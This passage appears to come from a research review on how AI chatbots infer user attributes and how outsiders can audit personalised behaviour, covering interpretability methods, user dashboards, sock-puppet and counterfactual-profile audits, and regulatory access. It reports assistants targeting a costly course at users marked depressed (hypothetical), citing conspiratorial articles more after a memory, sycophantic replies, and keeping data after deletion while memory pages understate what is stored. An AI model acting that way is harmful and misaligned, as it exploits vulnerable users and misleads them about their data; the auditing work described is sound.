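Anthropic has applied a related method to its own commercial models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method doesn't require researchers to choose questions in advance. It helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it began its reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with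 responses still in their original languages.

The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. The researchers trust general themes more than specific claims, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. A single mention of a user's divorce would therefore be a poor basis for a decision about that user.

### Belief Self-Distillation

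In September 2026, Holmov, Huang and colleagues, in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, combined reading and changing beliefs in a single method. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and about 58,000 conversations and prompts. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose 13 attributes, such as gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI, and list the possible values of each.
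2. After each conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives to each option. They average over different wordings and orders of the options. For income, the result might be $b=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ for low, middle and high.
3. They take the model's activations at the end of the conversation, which in Llama-3.1-8B are 4,096 numbers, and compress them into 128. This shorter list is the user vector.
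4. They add the user vector, converted back to full length, to the activations of a second copy of the model. The second copy sees the multiple-choice question but not the conversation, so everything it can know about the user comes from the vector.
5. The second copy answers with its own probabilities, $\hat b$. The researchers adjust the compression and the conversion until $\hat b$ is as close as possible to $b$. The model itself doesn't change.

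The quantity they minimise is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\hat b)\right],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\hat b)=\sum_i b_i\ln\frac{b_i}{\hat b_i},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over conversations and attributes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. If the second copy knew nothing and gave each income level a probability of one third, the divergence from the example in step 2 would be 0.20. If it answered $(0.5,\,0.35,\,0.15)$, the divergence would be only 0.02.

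The compression lost little information. Probes that read the 128 numbers scored within 4% of probes that read all the activations on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The vector was also much better for changing the model's beliefs. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with it changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the intended value, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. The advantage was smaller on the other two models. Holmov and colleagues also found that what a model infers about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

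The method also revealed what the models assume by default. The average user vector corresponded to a middle-income European man with no political leanings and good intentions, although the models were confident only about the intentions. This default probably reflects the conversations in the data.

Another result casts doubt on some earlier probes by showing that high test scores may not carry over to natural conversations. Probes trained on messages that announced an attribute scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on beliefs from natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations.

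### Checking a belief against what?

Holmov and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when it has to choose from a list, whereas Choi and colleagues define it by how the model behaves when the user asks for something else. These definitions can give different results, because a model that has to pick an income level will pick one even if it had not inferred the user's income before. Researchers have no independent record of the model's beliefs to settle which definition is right, so they can only check whether a measured belief predicts the model's behaviour and whether changing that belief changes the behaviour.

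Anyone who checks only a fixed list of attributes will also miss whatever isn't on it. None of the 13 attributes would show that a model had inferred a pregnancy or a bereavement. Choi and colleagues' decoder can answer questions about attributes absent from its training, but an auditor still has to think to ask about them.

The larger obstacle for outsiders is that all these ways of decoding activations require the network's internal numbers, which companies don't provide for their closed models. Anthropic can decode Claude's activations, while a regulator or a user has to rely on what Anthropic publishes. Open models are an imperfect substitute. Holmov and colleagues translated user vectors from one open model to another, which changed the second model's belief to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random translation. The translation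 also required activations from both models.

Regulators could instead require a company to run agreed probes and report the results, or to let an inspector run them on its premises. The company would not have to release the model, but the inspector would need to confirm that the tested model is the one the public uses.

### Would a dashboard give users control?

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed the chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation, and let the user change them. The nineteen people who tried it generally liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Some were uncomfortable with what the chatbot had inferred or worried about their privacy. The estimates were less accurate for women than for men.

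It is easier to make users feel they control a model's beliefs about them than to give them that control. When Holmov and colleagues' method was used to change one attribute, 37% of the answers about the other attributes also changed. A woman who corrected her income might unknowingly change the model's beliefs about her education or politics.

The labels on the controls can mislead as well. Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the assumptions that models had described, then used the probes to steer two Llama models. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made the replies less sycophantic, with little loss of general quality. But strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies vaguer, the opposite of what the researchers expected and probably of what a user would expect from turning up a control labelled "objective".

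Correcting a belief may also be the wrong remedy. If a chatbot assumes that a woman who writes about Linux is a man, switching the estimate to "female" could replace one set of stereotypes with another. She may not want her gender to influence the answers at all. Yan and colleagues found that removing the internal signal for an attribute often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one attribute without disturbing others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

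Users can correct some of a model's beliefs about them without special controls. When Cheng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to assume that the user was or was not seeking emotional support, the corresponding probe readings usually moved as intended. Someone who sees "seeking reassurance" on a display could therefore write that she wants a frank opinion. The correction would often be justified. For one set of messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of people thought the writer wanted comfort or encouragement from another person, but only 58% would expect it from an AI.

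But people may not act on what they see on a dashboard. *Neural Transparency* (2025) showed some participants the internal personality traits of a chatbot they were designing, such as how sycophantic it was likely to be. These participants revised their instructions about as often as those who weren't shown the traits, writing an average of 1.64 versions compared with 1.58. The experiment had only 80 participants, and people might react differently to a display about themselves than to one about a chatbot.

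A dashboard also lets other people read a passing inference. If it shows that the model estimates the woman is depressed, a colleague looking at her screen can see that, and the company may have a new record of her health. A safer design would calculate sensitive estimates only when she asks and delete them afterwards.

For her restaurant search, the most useful display might be a second list of recommendations made without the estimate of her income. She could ignore the estimate if the two lists were the same, or choose between the lists if the cheaper places disappeared from the second.

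## Can behaviour that differs for every user be audited from outside?

A second list of restaurants would show the woman how an estimate of her income affects her own search. A regulator needs to know how the assistant treats millions of other people, but can't see their profiles or conversations.

Researchers usually test language models by sending each question to a model that remembers nothing about the person asking, which works well if the model treats everyone the same. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) describes a personalised system as having a "family of behaviors", and a test with an empty profile samples only one of these. If an assistant recommends a €900 course only to users it has marked as probably depressed, a tester with a new account will never see the recommendation.

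### The answers real users get

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares tests of this kind with what people see in their own accounts. In the United States, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users logged in, pasted 13 set questions into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also put the questions directly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user information.

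Real accounts produced more varied answers than tests without a profile on all nine questions that asked for recommendations. When asked which companies the user might like, the model named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% in tests without a profile, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts.

The other four questions came from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. One multiple-choice question got all four possible answers across real accounts. But the researchers had picked benchmark questions whose answers already varied without a profile, so these four can't show how often personalisation changes the answer to a typical benchmark question.

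As a broader test, the researchers ran 514 benchmark questions for each of ten simulated users. Scores varied between users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard where the top two were 0.6 points apart. Gemini scored lower for the simulated users than in any run without one. However, some of the simulated users were just a stranger's conversation placed before the question, so the model may have been reacting to irrelevant text rather than to anything it inferred about a person.

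The comparison with real accounts has weaknesses too. A chatbot's app can add instructions or a location that a direct test lacks, so personal history may not explain the whole difference. Half the people who started the survey dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in. Still, the gap between 93% and 35% is large enough to show that a test without a profile is a poor guide to what users see.

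### How many profiles would an auditor need?

Suppose a user model consists of just 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user has children, is in debt or has been feeling low. That already allows $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ different profiles. An auditor can't try them all, but can test a random sample. If one profile in 1,000 triggers a harm every time, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ random profiles is $1-0.999^n$. For a 95% chance,

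$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so the auditor needs 2,995 profiles. If the harm occurs only one time in ten even with the right profile, the number rises to about 30,000. All of this is for a single request, and the auditor would have to repeat it for every other request of interest.

If an auditor tests 2,995 profiles and finds no case of the harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one profile in 1,000 triggers it. On a service with a billion users, the harm could still affect a million people, assuming all profiles are equally common.

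Auditors often start from one profile and change a single attribute at a time, because this makes it easy to see what caused a difference. It fails when a harm requires a combination. Suppose an assistant recommends the €900 course at these rates:

| | Not in debt | In debt |
|---|---|---|
| Not feeling low | 2% | 2% |
| Feeling low | 2% | 30% |

An auditor who tests an empty profile and then each of the 20 attributes on its own will use 21 profiles, none of them both in debt and feeling low. If each attribute is instead switched on at random with a 50% chance, a quarter of profiles will have both, and a set of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one such profile. The auditor would still have to repeat the request to notice the higher rate, then run further tests to find out which attributes caused it. Random profiles lose their advantage as the combination gets longer, since only one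 in 1,024 has ten particular attributes.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends crossed designs, in which each value of one attribute appears with each value of another, as in the table. This is practical for two or three attributes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than ten million answers but tests age, gender and race separately, because testing every combination would have taken too much computation.

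### Changing one sentence of memory

In a counterfactual profile test, an auditor repeats a request to a system with one element of the user model changed and compares the results. For the €900 course, a regulator would run the woman's request with and without the entry "probably depressed".

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, software for running such tests on an agent whose instructions, tools and memory the researcher controls. TRACE records everything the language model receives, so the researcher can see which memories reached it.

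Hagar used TRACE to test whether memory affects the sources an agent cites. The agent answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, including whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Nine came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, three from each group, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short memories, with no instructions on how to use it. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times under each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

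| What the memory said about the user | What Hagar measured | Change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a particular left-leaning publisher | Publisher is among the first three sources | +33.0 points |
| Likes a particular centrist publisher | Publisher is among the first three sources | +32.7 points |
| Likes a particular right-leaning publisher | Publisher is among the first three sources | +39.0 points |
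| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources, from −1 (left) to +1 (right) | +0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Same balance | −0.035, not significant |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Same balance | +0.123 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Answer cites the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points |

Remembered publisher preferences had a large effect on the sources cited. With a memory that the user liked a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6.1 Sol put that publisher among its first three sources in 78% of answers, up from 24%. Anthropic's Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so the memory mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. OpenAI's models cited about three, so the memory often determined whether the publisher appeared at all. Some readers would welcome this. The test measures the size of the change, and someone still has to judge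 whether it is good for the user.

The Republican memory had a smaller effect, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. All six models leaned left without any memory, which may be why the Democrat memory changed the answers less. Two memories gave only an occupation much more common in one party (college professor or real estate broker), and neither had a significant effect.

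Most of the rise in misinformation, 5 of the 6.3 points, came from a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the dubious articles in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without it. OpenAI's three models never cited them. Hagar's count also includes answers that cite an article to criticise it. Besides distrust, the memory mentioned that the user was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, so a model that brought up a conspiracy article to rebut it might be helping such a user. The experiment therefore shows that one short memory can expose people to more of this material, but not that it makes the model endorse it.

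Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance. Hagar repeated every trial and paired each answer with one produced without the memory, using the same question and order of articles. He randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within the pairs 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one he observed. One of the nine memories was a placebo, which said that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect, so the other results probably depend on what the memories said and not just on the extra text.

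An auditor needs many repeated tests to detect a rare harm. Claude Fable 5.1 cited the dubious articles in 20% of answers with the distrust memory and 6% without it, but with only 50 pairs the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. An auditor would need about 2,400 answers with each version of the profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 1% to 2%.

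TRACE also doesn't reproduce any commercial assistant. A real ChatGPT user may have hundreds of memories, and one sentence among them might matter less than it did alone, or more if it combines with others.

### The same attribute, conveyed differently

An auditor who wants to test the effect of gender has to decide how the model will learn it. Weeber and colleagues tried six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven language models. They then asked for medical and legal advice, salary suggestions, moral judgements and political writing. This gave 24 combinations of a task and an attribute, and they counted how many showed a significant difference between groups:

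| How the model learned the attribute | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| A typical name in the standing instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversations by someone from the group | 9 of 24 |
| An explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

An auditor would have found almost no bias using only names, but would have found it nearly everywhere using explicit statements. On moral judgements and political writing, the differences between Black and White users that appeared with conversation histories even reversed direction when the user stated their race.

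Abeliuk and colleagues argue that such disagreements are to be expected, because a name, a writing style and an explicit statement are different signals. The name María Quispe, for example, can suggest both ethnicity and social class to a Chilean reader. Auditors can respond by testing several cues, preferring those that occur in real use, and limiting their conclusions to the cues they tested. They can support the claim that a model gives different salary advice to users with the tested names, which is narrower than the claim that it is biased against women. Memory has also made explicit statements more realistic as cues, since a stored profile may well contain a sentence such as "User is a 58-year-old woman".

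Abeliuk and colleagues propose a common method for these tests, called Situated Interaction Auditing. Many bias tests examine how a model describes people other than the user, for instance whether it writes equally good reference letters for men and women. A model could pass them all and still give a woman more hesitant advice about negotiating her own salary. In the proposed method, auditors keep the wording of the request identical and change only the signals about who is asking. If the signal is a dialect, the wording has to change, but the requests must still mean the same thing.

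The auditors then compare the answers on measures such as the amount of hedging, the points covered and the salary suggested. Choosing these measures in advance prevents auditors from testing dozens and reporting only those that show a difference. In a trial with Chilean names, three models and nine kinds of task, the most consistent differences were in answers about employment.

### Invented people on real services

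A sock-puppet audit tests a service from outside with artificial accounts that differ in controlled ways. Unlike TRACE, it examines the product that people use, but the auditor sees only what the service displays.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They gave each person about 83 personal attributes with unusual values, so an assistant that later produced one was almost certainly remembering it rather than guessing. They mentioned the attributes in ordinary chats, then asked the assistants about them. The memory pages that users can see contained about 20% less information, on average, than the assistants had stored. All five assistants still disclosed some of the information 48 hours after the researchers deleted all the chats and memories.

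A finding like the last one doesn't require thousands of profiles, because one confirmed failure is enough to disprove a company's claim that deletion removes everything, though no number of successful deletions would prove it.

Jarin and colleagues had to write software that operated each website like a user, because the models' developer APIs don't include the memory feature. Collecting the data this way was slow, taking about 400 hours over two months. At that rate, testing 2,995 profiles on one service would take about 120,000 hours, although most audits would need fewer questions per profile. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, and Grok's bot defences blocked the researchers.

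Companies can also change a model without warning, so an audit describes a service only at the time of the test. Comparisons between profiles can still be valid if the auditor tests the profiles during the same period and in random order, because an update then affects them all alike. Hagar used a random order for this reason and recorded which model the provider said had answered. Auditors can also rerun the same test after each major update.

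### Accounts run by AI agents

Simple sock puppets follow a script, so they are poor substitutes for people on a service that responds to everything a user does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days, starting on US election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each with demographic details and a political outlook. GPT-4o read every post X showed an account and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted, to limit their effect on real users.

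Each persona had 80 accounts, all with the same instructions for GPT-4o. Twenty gave X the persona's own details, 20 gave a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. Real people aged 25 and 60 usually behave differently online, so a difference between their feeds could come from their age or from what they clicked. In this experiment, the accounts compared for age differed at the start only in the age they displayed, and the same instructions governed how they reacted.

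The researchers compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed. They were 80% more common there for left-leaning personas, but right-leaning personas saw no significant difference between the feeds.

Changing the displayed age, gender or location had almost no effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two were significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. But the effects on individual personas pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out. Of 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six types of content measured, including toxic, polarising and left-leaning posts. Each group had only 20 accounts,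 too few to identify reliably which personas X treated differently. Still, an auditor who looked only at the averages would have missed the differences.

One remedy is to report results for the worst-off group as well as the average. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) cites one such measure, the smallest performance gain that any group can expect from personalisation. If it is negative, personalisation makes at least one group worse off. The measure can only cover groups that the auditor has thought to define.

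These results come from new accounts during an unusual month. X's feed selects existing posts, whereas an assistant writes new text for each user, which is harder to score. The method should still work on assistants, since an AI agent could chat with one for weeks in the same way.

### How well do invented users match real ones?

An invented user history may lack whatever makes an assistant behave badly with a real person. *MemAudit* (2026) tests agents' memories with invented users, so the researchers know exactly what an agent should have learned about each one. But all the profiles are of people in the United States, and the test doesn't cover people who guard their privacy or whose circumstances change quickly.

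Wang and colleagues could check their simulated users against the real accounts. When they gave the models random past conversations, the recommendations varied less than they did for real users. The recommendations tended to vary more with short written profiles, such as one of a mayor who is also a retired grandparent. Neither method reproduced what real users saw, although profiles that better matched the actual population might.

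Artificial accounts are therefore good evidence that an attribute can change an answer, but weak evidence of how often it does in practice. Auditors can improve these accounts by comparing a small sample of them with real accounts, as Wang and colleagues did, and adjusting the invented profiles until the two agree.

### Users as auditors

Real users' histories avoid this problem. Dash and colleagues' study of donated ChatGPT records showed what ChatGPT had saved about real people, which no invented account could have revealed. But donated records alone can't show what the assistant would have said to the same person with a different profile. With the donor's permission, researchers could try to find out by repeating old requests with one memory removed.

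Donating a conversation history carries a considerable privacy risk, because it can reveal private facts about other people, such as a brother's divorce, as well as about the donor. Removing names offers limited protection now that AI agents can identify people from the remaining details. Researchers can reduce the risk by letting donors delete conversations first, analysing the records on a secure computer and publishing only totals. But they would still be studying volunteers, who may have less to hide than other users.

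Users can also look for problems in their own conversations. Cha argues that audits by researchers often rest on three faulty assumptions: that researchers can specify harms without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time. For example, someone might at first enjoy getting recipes from their own culture, but later feel insulted that the assistant never suggests anything else. Cha proposes letting users work with their communities to report and contest such behaviour as it happens. A system called WeAudit already lets people examine AI outputs with others and report problems to developers.

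Cha's paper makes its argument without an experiment and deals only with harms that people notice and feel bad about. Users can readily report an insulting assumption, but they can't easily report a cheaper flight that the assistant never mentioned, because they don't see other people's answers. They may also like an answer that serves them poorly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 3,000 cases and found a trade-off between how useful personalised answers seemed and how much personalisation distorted them.

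Reporting problems is also unpaid work, and Cha warns that it would fall most heavily on minorities, whom the system is more likely to misjudge. Having the assistant learn each person's idea of harm would reduce this work but require those users to reveal even more about themselves. It would be reasonable for users to report suspicious cases and for paid auditors to test them with controlled profiles.

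### Access to the company's own systems

A company can run much better experiments than outsiders can. X once compared its algorithmic and chronological feeds by assigning real users to them at random, and Meta has allowed similar experiments. Morosini and colleagues consider such studies the strongest evidence of cause and effect. The studies are rare because the company decides whether they happen.

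European law may give outsiders a stronger right to examine AI systems. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated in this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Its duties will include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). These duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so it isn't clear whether an auditor could examine how memory affects a conversation about someone's mood.

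Logs alone would not be enough, because they contain only the answers that users received. The most useful addition would be the ability to replay requests. An auditor would draw a random sample of real requests inside the company's systems, run each one with and without one part of the user model, and take away only the overall results. The company would need to keep the model version and memories used for each request. As with probes, the auditor would also need proof that the tested system is the one the public uses. People's conversations would stay on the company's servers, although running new analyses on them would still require a legal basis.

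Companies could help auditors in some less intrusive ways. Wang and colleagues ask them to explain how they personalise answers and to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble the real population. With a direct connection that includes memory, auditors would not have to operate websites through a browser. Companies could also supply decoded activations to help auditors decide which inferences about users to test.

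### Which claims can auditors support?

| Claim | Can outsiders establish it now? | Access that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A known attribute changes a particular answer on average | Yes, for the cues, requests and model version they test | A direct connection that includes memory |
| A particular failure can happen | Yes, one confirmed and repeatable case is enough | Logs of which memories the assistant used |
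| A harm affects a certain share of users | Only roughly, from volunteers or simulated users | Random samples of real requests |
| An entry in one user's profile changed her recommendations | Rarely, because outsiders can't restore her exact profile | A replay with and without the entry |
| The assistant harms nobody | No | None would be enough |

Even full access wouldn't let an auditor prove the last claim. If an auditor replayed a million random requests and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would cause about 3,000 harms a day. New memories and new models would also create situations that the sample didn't contain. A regulator can instead set a maximum rate for a specified harm, require regular tests against it, and investigate individual complaints.

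The case of the woman with the €900 course would be fairly simple to investigate if the company had kept her profile. An inspector could replay her request 100 times with the entry "probably depressed" and 100 times without it. If the course appeared 60 times with the entry and twice without it, the company would have trouble denying that the entry affected the recommendation.
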